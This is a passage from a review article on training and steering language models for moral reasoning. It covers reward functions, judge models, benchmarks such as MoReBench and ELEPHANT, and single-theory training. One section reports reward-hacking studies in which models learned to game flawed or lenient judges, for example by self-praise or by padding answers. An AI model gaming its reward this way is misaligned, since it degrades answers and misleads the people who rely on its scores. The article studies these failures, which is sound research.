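where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get values of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. To keep each step small, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

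Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Clipping removes the benefit of moving this ratio beyond $1 \pm \varepsilon$. The last term penalises the model for drifting from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

DAPO changes GRPO by dropping the drift penalty, penalising overlong answers and raising the upper clipping limit. The original limit of 0.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one update, while one already at 0.9 is hardly restricted. Raising the limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update.

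Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, proposed matching a distribution instead of seeking the maximum. Their method trains the model so that

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(x,y)),$$

which makes better answers more common without eliminating the others. Suppose "report today" has a reward of 0.8, "talk to him first" has 0.7, and there are no other answers. With $\beta = 10$, the model should give the first answer 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent. A pure reward-maximiser would always give the first. On six maths benchmarks, FlowRL scored on average 10.0 percent higher than GRPO.

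Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with FlowRL and four reward-maximising methods, including the older PPO and REINFORCE++. The scores are for a single answer per question.

| Method | Qwen, general cases | Qwen, theory cases | Llama, general cases | Llama, theory cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
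| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

All the methods raised the scores, and DAPO did best in every column, but it is much harder to tell what the models learned. Zhang and colleagues don't describe separating the training dilemmas from the test dilemmas, and they mention a validation set only for the judge. Because half of *MoReBench*'s 1,000 cases are private, the models may have practised on the same cases that produced these scores. The paper also doesn't state whether GPT-5 or the small judge did the final grading. If the small judge did, the same grader rewarded the models in training and scored them in the test. DAPO's gains were as large on the theory cases as on the general ones (0.31 and 0.30 for Qwen), although the small judge was much less accurate on the theory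 cases.

### Does moral reasoning need diverse answers?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training moral reasoning does not necessarily require algorithms that preserve diversity. Their results support the narrower claim that FlowRL, which does preserve diversity, did not earn the highest scores from these rubrics. FlowRL still beat PPO and GRPO in every column, and the reward-maximising methods differed more from one another than DAPO did from FlowRL.

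The two families are also closer than their names suggest. In practice, FlowRL multiplies its target by the original model's probability for each answer. Leaving aside some adjustments for length and stability, matching that target is mathematically the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the ordinary reward-maximising objective with a drift penalty. DAPO, for its part, raised the clipping limit specifically to keep answers diverse. A comparison of DAPO with FlowRL is therefore a poor test of whether diversity helps.

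More importantly, the score doesn't measure diversity. The judge grades each answer separately, so a model that always advises the pharmacist to report could score as well as one that sometimes makes a good case for waiting. Preserving diversity could raise the score only indirectly, by helping the model find better answers during training.

To explain the result, the researchers took 500 high-reward answers to each question and plotted them by similarity of meaning. In the six examples they show, answers to maths problems formed several clusters and answers to moral dilemmas mostly formed one. They infer that good moral answers draw on a few ethically appropriate frameworks. But the rubric determines which answers get a high reward. Zhu and Lazar argue that many of *MoReBench*'s criteria require points that a good answer might leave out. If they are right, the criteria would make high-scoring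 answers more alike even if other lines of argument were just as good.

In one of the published cases, a fashion blogger's career would benefit from praising a badly made dress. Zhang and colleagues print two answers from each of three trained models, including the one trained with FlowRL. All six answers list the pros and cons, then recommend writing an honest but constructive review and talking privately with the brand. This is sensible advice that perhaps most thoughtful people would give. The case cannot show whether the models would also give similar answers to a dilemma that has no comfortable compromise.

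### How models learn to game a judge

Wang and colleagues tested reward hacking by training Qwen3 4B with a deliberately flawed judge. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They also recorded the score without this bonus, and the two scores diverged in six of eight experiments, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before this training. Training with the unaltered judge raised its score to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large and easy to get, so these experiments show how hacking develops but not how common it is.

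Judge models make grading errors even when nobody has planted a flaw in them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, which *MoReBench* also uses). Three frontier models checked the grades. The weak judge agreed with this panel on 76 to 83 percent of criteria, and the strong judge on about 92 percent.

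Among the criteria that the weak judge said the model had just begun to meet, the share that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Typical errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement and accepting something the answer only implied. A judge could easily make the same errors with a moral rubric. If a criterion asks the answer to explain how loyalty weighs against patient safety, a lenient judge may accept an answer that only mentions both.

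Zhang and colleagues' small judge falls between these two on general dilemmas and below the weak one on the theory cases. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one measures agreement with GPT-5 and the other agreement with a panel. Still, 69 percent agreement is low for a judge that supplies the reward throughout a model's training.

Even with a better judge, training can make answers worse in ways the rubric barely penalises. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original model's 85.8 percent of the time when using the rubric. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers 78.4 percent of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very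 little penalised errors or padding. Zhang and colleagues' formula penalises harmful advice heavily, but it does nothing about padding unless a criterion mentions it. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for moral answers.

### A model that judges its own arguments

The other design needs no rubric for each case. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemma 4 4B on dilemmas from four novels, *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found 185 candidate dilemmas and translated each into logic, with a premise $P$ describing the situation and two duties $D_1$ and $D_2$. A logic solver then checked three things:

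- $P$ and $D_1$ can both hold.
- $P$ and $D_2$ can both hold.
- $P$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ cannot all hold together.

The check is meant to exclude dilemmas that have an easy compromise, and 156 dilemmas passed. But the solver receives only the translation. If the larger model encodes the pharmacist's duties as "report him" and "do not report him", the case passes, even though the encoding omits the option of talking to him today and reporting him tomorrow. The worked example in the model's instructions, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, fails the check because it lists the theft as a given fact, so the duty not to steal can never hold. The researchers acknowledge that the solver verifies the encoding, not the story, and that the encoding cannot represent one duty outweighing the other.

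Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, each with a different ethical framework, for a total of 780 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers that argued strictly from the assigned framework. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 56 comparisons per prompt. It was told to consider 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections, and then choose the better argument overall. If its choice changed when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

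The comparisons yield a strength $s_i$ for each answer through a formula that allows for ties:

$$P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1.$$

With $\nu = 2$ and two equally strong answers, each wins a third of the time and the remaining third are ties. The reward subtracts a penalty for answers that are long compared with others in the group, and the training signal is the difference between an answer's reward and the average of the other seven:

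$$r_i = s_i - \lambda\,\frac{|y_i| - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in its group. The training otherwise follows GRPO, except that it adjusts only the visible answer, not the thinking before it.

The researchers checked the judge, a 4B model, on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it made the same choice regardless of the order in which the arguments appeared, it agreed with people 78.5 percent of the time, only slightly less than a 31B model at 80.4 percent. The 4B model's choices were inconsistent on a third of the pairs, compared with a tenth for the 31B model. By these measures, the 4B model was a reasonable but inconsistent judge of argument quality. The check did not cover the model's own answers to the dilemmas.

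### What the model learned

Training changed the model's style more than its ethics. When it answered the same dilemmas on a second pass through the data, it used "must" and "should" more often than on the first, and "because", "although" and "even if" less often. Nearly every feature changed in the same direction whichever framework the model had been assigned. Training on dilemmas invented by a model produced most of the same change, so the novels contributed little.

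The judge's overall choices mostly matched its ratings of how well an argument helped settle the issue and answered objections. However, words that usually introduce a concession, such as "although", became less common. A model can answer an objection without them, but the judge may also have mistaken a confident tone for a good reply.

Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training, despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it can't stop all of them from growing together.

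### Consistent but not correct

The researchers then tested the model on MoralChoice and two further benchmarks. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, which is excessive protection of the user's self-image. On posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the eight models in the original study often approved of behavior that other users had condemned, missing 42 percent of such cases on average. *ELEPHANT* covers several habits:

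- **Moral sycophancy** is taking the writer's side whichever party is writing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. A sycophantic model tells the writer that they were in the right, and tells the mother the same when she describes the quarrel.
- **Framing acceptance** is answering within the user's description of the problem without questioning it. If the pharmacist asks how to protect her colleague over "a few missing boxes", such an answer offers tips and never asks whether patients went short.
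- **Indirectness** is hedging or softening advice.

*MORABLES* (2025) contains 709 fables, mostly from Aesop, each paired with its moral. In DeepMind's test, the model had to pick the right moral from five options.

The researchers also tried giving the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, either picked at random or chosen to show the behavior they wanted. The table shows percentages, and lower is better in every row but the last.

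| Test | Before training | After training | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places (ambiguous MoralChoice cases) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2 | 7.5 | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Indirectness | 25.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not comparable | not comparable |

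After training, the model changed its verdict less than half as often when the order of the options was swapped, and it hedged much less. But it sided with both parties to a quarrel about as often as before, accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and scored 3.1 points lower on the fables.

Consistency is only loosely related to correctness. Suppose every case has one right option. If a model changes its verdict in a fraction $f$ of cases when the two options swap places, it is wrong once in each of those cases, so its accuracy over both orders is at most $1 - f/2$. Reducing $f$ from 14.3 to 6.6 percent raises this maximum from 92.9 to 96.7 percent. It doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, since a model that always picks the worse option is perfectly consistent.

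Training made the model more consistent at one task but less consistent at the other, judging pairs of arguments. Its choice depended on the arguments' order 38.5 percent of the time after training, up from 29.9 percent before. Since the model was its own judge, its rewards probably became less reliable as training went on.

Some of the evidence for worse judgment is weak, partly because the evaluated model scored its own framing acceptance. When the 31B model scored the same answers, the rate rose from 54.3 to 58.6 percent. Both judges found an increase, but their rates differed tenfold. *FIGS* (2026), another test of sycophancy, also found that *ELEPHANT*'s framing measure can flag correct replies. Moral sycophancy is the better measure because it needs no judge. The fables test something narrower than moral judgment, because picking Aesop's moral partly depends on interpreting an allegory.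 All these results come from one small model, with one training run for each version, although the same pattern appeared in all three trained versions.

The training compares poorly with the four examples. Even random examples made verdicts steadier than training did, so the model could already give stable verdicts and needed only a hint. The chosen examples also lowered moral sycophancy by 18.5 points, which training failed to do. But they made the model accept the user's framing far more often and call 32 of 587 easy MoralChoice cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without examples. Like training, examples chosen to correct one fault don't seem to improve judgment in general.

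### Why a better argument need not bring a better verdict

Zhang and colleagues' training raised scores on *MoReBench*'s rubrics, and DeepMind's moved its model's style toward what the judge preferred. Only the DeepMind researchers tested the result with measures unrelated to the reward, and they found that the model's verdicts were steadier but its moral judgment was no better. Nobody has run such tests on Zhang and colleagues' models, which might do better because experts wrote their rubrics for particular dilemmas and included criteria for harmful advice.

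Even with an excellent judge, reinforcement learning may fail to improve a model's moral conclusions. *MoReBench*'s rubrics gave almost equal scores to strong essays for opposite conclusions. Training on these scores would reward the model for arguing well, whatever its conclusion, and give it hardly any incentive to reach the better one. DeepMind's prompts went further by assigning the framework in advance, so the model practised arguing from a given starting point but never practised rejecting one. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to adopt the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's.

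A program can detect some faults in moral reasoning. For example, it can check whether a model tells a pharmacist she was right to report her colleague, then tells the colleague she was wrong when he describes the same events, even though the program cannot judge who was right. Developers could penalize this inconsistency. A model could still avoid the penalty by always blaming the same kind of person, such as whoever broke a rule, so developers would also need paired cases in which changing one fact should reverse the verdict.

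## How is a model trained to follow one ethical theory?

Rewarding a model for good arguments does not determine which conclusion it should reach. Some researchers decide this in advance by choosing one ethical theory and training a model to follow it. This training has changed which options small models choose and which theory they name, but it is much less clear that any model has learned to reason from the theory.

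### Why choose a single theory?

The main attraction of training a model to follow one ethical theory is predictability. Suppose a hospital wants a model that never helps staff falsify records, whatever good might come of it. If the hospital could train the model to follow a strict form of deontology, it could write the expected answers in advance and check the model's answers against them. A pluralist model would be harder to audit, because two careful pluralists can weigh loyalty and patient safety differently without either making a mistake.

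Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, argue that ordinary training on human preferences leaves a model's values implicit, because the model infers them from the answers raters preferred. If designers write the values into a reward instead, people can inspect them, and the designers don't have to pay for ratings. Naming a theory in the prompt costs even less, but the effect depends on the wording and lasts only while the prompt is in use.

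Training a model to follow an ethical theory does not make the theory correct. A model that reliably applies a bad theory still gives bad advice, even though it is easy to audit.

### Rewarding a theory's choices and vocabulary

In *MoralReason*, An and Du started from MoralChoice's 680 ambiguous scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an action under each theory. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him under utilitarianism and refused to under the other two theories. Unlike the labels in MoralChoice, which people wrote, the theory labels record only Claude's interpretation of what each theory requires.

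Claude's three theories agreed in about three quarters of the scenarios, even though MoralChoice had selected them for being hard. The researchers kept the 171 on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They then trained Qwen3 4B separately for each theory with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = R_{\text{align}} + \min(0.3\,n,\ 2).$$

$R_{\text{align}}$ is 3 if the model chooses the theory's action, −1 if it chooses the other action, and −3 if its choice is unclear. $n$ is the number of the theory's keywords that appear in the model's reasoning.

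The cap of 2 ensures that a wrong choice full of keywords (at most 1 point) never beats a right choice with none (3 points). The researchers argue that the cap prevents superficial alignment, in which a model uses the right words but makes the wrong choice. However, a right choice with seven keywords earns the full 5 points even if the argument is bad. If "duty" is on the deontological list, "I have no duty here" counts as much as a careful account of what the duty requires.

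The test prompt named no theory, and the results depend only on the model's choices. For each theory $f$, the raw score $s_f$ is the share of that theory's preferred actions that the model chose. A softmax then turns the three raw scores into alignment scores that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences.

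| Model | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained toward utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained toward deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained toward virtue ethics | never above the starting scores | | |

The gains are 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. A model can score 0.964 for utilitarianism without choosing the utilitarian action 96 percent of the time. If $\tau$ were 0.1, for example, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 80 percent of cases, the virtuous one in 42 percent and the deontological one in 38 percent would get the scores in the second row. (The percentages can add up to more than 100 because two theories always share an action.) At the same temperature, the original model's lean toward virtue ethics would be a lead of only about 10 percentage points.

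Unless the researchers shuffled the options, a model could also match many of the labels by learning to prefer the first or the second option. The published label shares seem to cover all 680 scenarios. If they do, the utilitarian action was the second option in at least 70 percent of the disputed cases, and the deontological action was the first option in more than 60 percent.

The virtue-ethics run failed, and the model's score fell during training. The researchers suggest that the model already leaned so far toward virtue ethics that further training could not help. That might explain a flat score but not a falling one, and a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. The deontology run was also unstable. Its score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then declined. The published score of 0.657 is that peak, which the researchers found by looking at the test cases.

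They call the test out-of-distribution because none of its scenarios appeared in training. But the training and test scenarios both come from MoralChoice, and each describes a short situation with two options. The test therefore can't show whether the utilitarian model would reason as a utilitarian about the pharmacist, who has more than two options and does not know all the facts.

### Learning a theory from another model's preferences

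Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, tried to reward the reasoning more directly. They treated the five subsets of ETHICS as five theories and trained a separate model for each in these steps:

1. Fine-tune Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, on labelled ETHICS examples.
2. Have larger models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2, write justifications for ETHICS cases.
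3. Have Gemini choose the better of two justifications by the standards of the theory.
4. Train a reward model, a small model that scores answers, to reproduce these choices.
5. Use reinforcement learning to move the fine-tuned model toward answers with higher scores.

In a second version, GPT-OSS replaced the small reward model and scored the answers directly. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the ETHICS labels.

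| Subset | Original model | After fine-tuning | Small reward model | GPT-OSS as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3 | 96.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| Deontology | 51.2 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Justice | 57.9 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 |

Reinforcement learning erased nearly all the gains from fine-tuning, and those gains were smaller than they look. The researchers found that the order of the two options in the utilitarian subset reveals the answer, which probably inflated the score of 96.9. In the virtue subset, about four of every five items pair a scene with a trait it does not show, so a model that always answered "no" would also score about 80.

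Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame reward hacking. Both judges scored even good answers between 0 and 0.3 out of 1, and the researchers suspect the model learned that generic answers scored better. But when the small reward models compared answers, the models trained with them beat the models that were only fine-tuned just 15 to 49 percent of the time. A model that had learned to exploit its judge should win such comparisons. It seems more likely that the training failed to raise the reward, perhaps because the scores were badly scaled.

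It is also doubtful that the reward models learned ethical theories. The test treated Gemini's justifications as better than Llama 2's, so a reward model could do well by recognising Gemini's style. The justice model instead preferred Llama 2's justifications about 94 percent of the time. The researchers counted this as a success because those justifications were more detailed, but a preference for detail doesn't show that the model learned a theory of justice.

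### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues avoided judge models by working in a setting where a formula can compute the reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with three main kinds of reward:

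- The **selfish** reward is the model's own points.
- The **utilitarian** reward is both players' points added together.
- The **deontological** reward is a penalty of $-\xi$ for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

| Model's move | Opponent's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological, if the opponent cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
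| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | $-\xi$ |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | $-\xi$ |

Cooperating adds 2 to the players' combined points whatever the opponent does, so the utilitarian reward favors cooperating even with someone who defects every time. The deontological reward penalizes neither move after the opponent has defected. A fourth reward subtracts the penalty from the model's own points. Since defecting earns the model 1 more point than cooperating, any penalty above 1 makes cooperation the better immediate choice after the opponent has cooperated.

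The model played against a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move, or against another model that was also being trained. The prompt listed the points and the previous moves but called the options "action1" and "action2", so that the model could not rely on descriptions of the game in its earlier training data. The researchers report that the model learned the intended strategies with both moral rewards, and that further training could undo a selfish strategy. They also report that some moral strategies carried over to several other games defined by a table of payoffs.

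This is the easiest training method to audit, because anyone can read the reward and work out what it favours. But the reward captures only a small part of each theory. "Do not defect against a cooperator" is one duty, whereas the pharmacist has several that conflict. The model also had to answer without explaining its reasoning, so its choices are the only evidence of what it learned. In the training game, "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" lead to the same moves. A game in which the cooperative-looking move lowers the total would show which rule the model had learned. *MoralReason* also objects that the training and test games are too similar to establish that a model generalises.

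Later researchers have varied the design. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead, training GPT-4o on the moves that a self-interested player or a morally motivated one would make according to a formula from economics. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) extended the prisoner's dilemma method to models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and rewarded moral reasoning rather than moral actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the reasoning on criteria that include whether it is consistently deontological and whether it supports the chosen action. The method therefore relies on a judge model again, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not checked this judge against human moral judgments.

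### Steering a model without training it

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. In the simplest version, researchers record the hidden states when the model has an ordinary instruction and again when it has an instruction to judge as a utilitarian. The average difference is a vector $v$, which they then add to the hidden state $h$ at each step:

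$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering is quick to switch on or off and needs no theory in the prompt. But it is hard to know in advance what a given $\alpha$ will do.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, published in May, tried to make the strength meaningful. A user gives utilitarianism a weight between 0 and 1, and deontology gets the rest. The researchers looked for layers in which the same attention heads (the parts that combine information from earlier words) help predict both utilitarian and deontological labels, but the units that process their output differ between the theories. Blocking one theory's units at these points pushed the model toward the other theory. From the blocked models' hidden states they extracted a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$. At each step they make the smallest change to $h$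 that satisfies

$$k\,(d-u)\cdot h = \log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U},$$

where $k$ is a scaling constant and $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ are the two weights. With $k = 1$ and a utilitarian weight of 0.7, the hidden state must align with $u$ more than with $d$ by about 0.85.

The researchers tested three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on 495 Reddit dilemmas. They measured how likely a model was to continue the words "From a" with "utilitarian" rather than "deontological". Averaged over eleven weights from 0 to 1, Llama 2 missed the requested probability by 2.2 percentage points and Vicuna by 4.7. When the researchers stated the weights in the prompt instead, the errors were 15.1 and 17.4 points. Simple blocking was less dependable. Blocking Vicuna's deontological units should have raised its probability of naming utilitarianism, but lowered it from 81 to 61 percent.

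The method gives precise control over which theory a model names, but it is partly circular. The researchers found each theory's units by how strongly they align with the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology", then measured how often the model produces those words. A weight of 0.7 makes the model present its answer as utilitarian about 70 percent of the time, rather than giving welfare 70 percent of the weight in each answer.

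Annotators read 100 answers from each model and judged whether the justification matched the theory it named. It did in 81 percent of Llama's answers and 85 percent of Vicuna's. These results are encouraging, but the annotators did not judge whether the justification would also have matched the other theory. For example, "Report him, because patients depend on the stock" could fit either theory.

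### Interchangeable vectors

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, published in October, ran the missing comparison on ordinary steering vectors. They built Kantian and utilitarian vectors in the same way for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory, ignoring whether it merely named one. If $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score of an answer written with the utilitarian vector, and so on, the test computes

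$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\,\big],$$

which is 0 if the two vectors have the same effect.

Prompts that named or defined a theory separated Kantian from utilitarian answers very well, with values between 0.74 and 0.98. In the main experiment, every kind of vector fell well short of 1/12, the smallest difference the researchers considered useful. At the higher strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5 to 31 percent of pairs, depending on the model, which a flaw in the judge could not explain.

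The researchers explain the result by splitting the vectors into a shared part $s$ and a part $d$ that differs:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d.$$

The part of a vector that differs between theories makes up only 5 to 8 percent of its squared length. The shared part closely resembles the change produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, but not the change produced by a paragraph of unrelated filler. So a vector labelled "utilitarian" mostly acts as a general request to apply ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, did move answers in different directions, so the test can detect a difference when there is one.

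Xu and Sun's results do not refute Yuan and colleagues, whose method targets the part that differs and edits several layers. But when Xu and Sun steered along that part alone, at its natural size, it produced about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector did. Stronger steering produced 25 to 40 percent before the answers deteriorated. Xu and Sun did not run Yuan and colleagues' full procedure or use the same models. Their main experiment had only eight test situations, though 24 more gave the same result for the main type of vector. A second judge model also agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores.

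The models can evidently distinguish the theories, since a prompt alone produced the right kind of reasons. But nobody has yet found a single place or direction inside a model that encodes the difference. Until someone does, it is safer to describe a steered model by what the researchers measured, such as "names deontology more often", than to call it a deontologist.

The same caution applies to the trained models, and a simple test would help with both. Researchers could ask a "utilitarian" and a "deontological" model about the pharmacist's colleague, remove the theories' names from the answers, and see whether readers can match each answer to its theory. They could then repeat the test with the surplus-medicine version of the case, where the two theories imply different answers, and check whether the models' answers differ in the same way.

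## Does training on one ethical theory narrow or distort judgment?

A hospital that trains a model to follow one ethical theory can check the model's answers against that theory, but the model's judgment may get worse in other ways. There are four main worries:

- The model may notice fewer moral considerations, because its theory treats the others as irrelevant.
- It may give bad verdicts in the cases where its theory is weakest.
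- It may become less accurate on moral tests that have little to do with the theory.
- It may behave unpredictably in kinds of case that its training did not cover.

Experiments, mostly on small open models, provide some evidence that training on one ethical theory narrows a model's judgment, mixed evidence that it reduces accuracy, and signs that the model's behavior in new kinds of cases is hard to predict. They barely test the verdicts a model gives in cases where the theory it was trained on is weakest.

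### One small model, four constitutions

The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, published in June 2026 by Del Pinal and colleagues. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that followed instructions but had no safety training, and wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Three set out consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth, which draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, requires the model to leave all ultimate goals to humans.

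A much larger model then used each constitution to rewrite Mistral's harmful answers. When asked for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation, Mistral had listed more than 35. The larger model replaced this list with a refusal under all four constitutions, but the reasons differed. The consequentialist refusal warned of distress and lost trust in the team. The deontological one called ruining someone's reputation "never the right course of action, no matter the circumstances". Taken literally, this would also count against reporting the pharmacist's colleague.

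Each training set had 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half refusals of this kind. Each of the four constitutions had one broad set, whose refusals covered many sorts of harmful request, and two narrow sets, one covering only harassment and the other only illegal acts. Training one model on each set produced twelve models.

### Does the model stop seeing the other side?

Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether the models had taken on their theories' outlooks by asking them whether they would make each of 360 statements about ethics. A Claude model judged whether each answer agreed with the theory that the statement was meant to test. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the theory for some of the models.

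| Model | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63 | 61 | 93 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13 | 82 | 72 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32 | 84 | 76 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56 | 75 | 86 |
| Deontological, broad | 63 | 16 | 80 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96 | 35 | 89 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94 | 60 | 96 |
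| Virtue ethics, broad | 69 | 59 | 90 |

The models mostly moved toward the theories they were trained on, although none of their training examples asked about ethical theory. However, the broadly trained deontological model agreed with deontology no more than before, and differed mainly in rejecting utilitarianism. The virtue-ethics models could not increase their agreement much, because the original model already agreed with 93 percent of the virtue-ethics statements. The subordinate models are harder to interpret, as the broadly trained one hedged so often that it agreed less with every outlook, including deference to authority.

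A model can reject a rival theory and still notice the same considerations. One of the deontological statements is that people should follow moral rules without considering the consequences, which many pluralists would reject too. Another is much milder, "I have a duty to uphold justice and honesty in my actions". A model that rejects the second has lost something important, but both statements count equally toward the scores. The judge also seems to have graded the reasons, not just the answers. When one consequentialist model said that improving one's character is worthwhile because it leads to good outcomes, the judge marked this as disagreement with virtue ethics.

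Still, we should expect some narrowing if the training works. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that most ethical theories treat certain facts as reasons for or against an action but disagree about which facts count. A utilitarian model that never mentions the pharmacist's promise to report losses may be applying its theory correctly, but it would give the pharmacist worse advice.

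The score for virtue ethics also fell sharply in *MoralReason* after training toward deontology, but the three scores in that study always add up to 1, so a rise in one has to lower the combined total of the other two.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, came closer to testing what a model can still recognise, though they studied cultural values rather than ethical theories. For each of six pairs of opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side or the other, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. They then used new questions to test which side the model chose by default, whether it could answer from either side when instructed to, and whether it could tell which answer expressed which value.

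The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they became worse at following and recognising the opposing side, and the Llama models ended up near zero on both. When the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually failed to recognise the right answer too, so most of these failures were not just refusals.

A small amount of training in matching answers to values restored both abilities to over 90 percent, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Some models that could no longer pick the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, at least until they were trained further. The models had probably learned to answer multiple-choice questions in one way, more than they had forgotten the other side. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, as it found that models already distinguish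 several kinds of moral concern after their first training on internet text, and that later training adjusts these distinctions rather than creating them.

### Are verdicts worse where the theory is weakest?

Critics often object that strict deontologists think it is wrong to lie even to protect someone from harm, and that utilitarians have to approve of any lie that does enough good. Nokhiz and colleagues note that a virtue ethicist may instead try to balance truthfulness with preventing harm, which avoids both extremes but gives less guidance.

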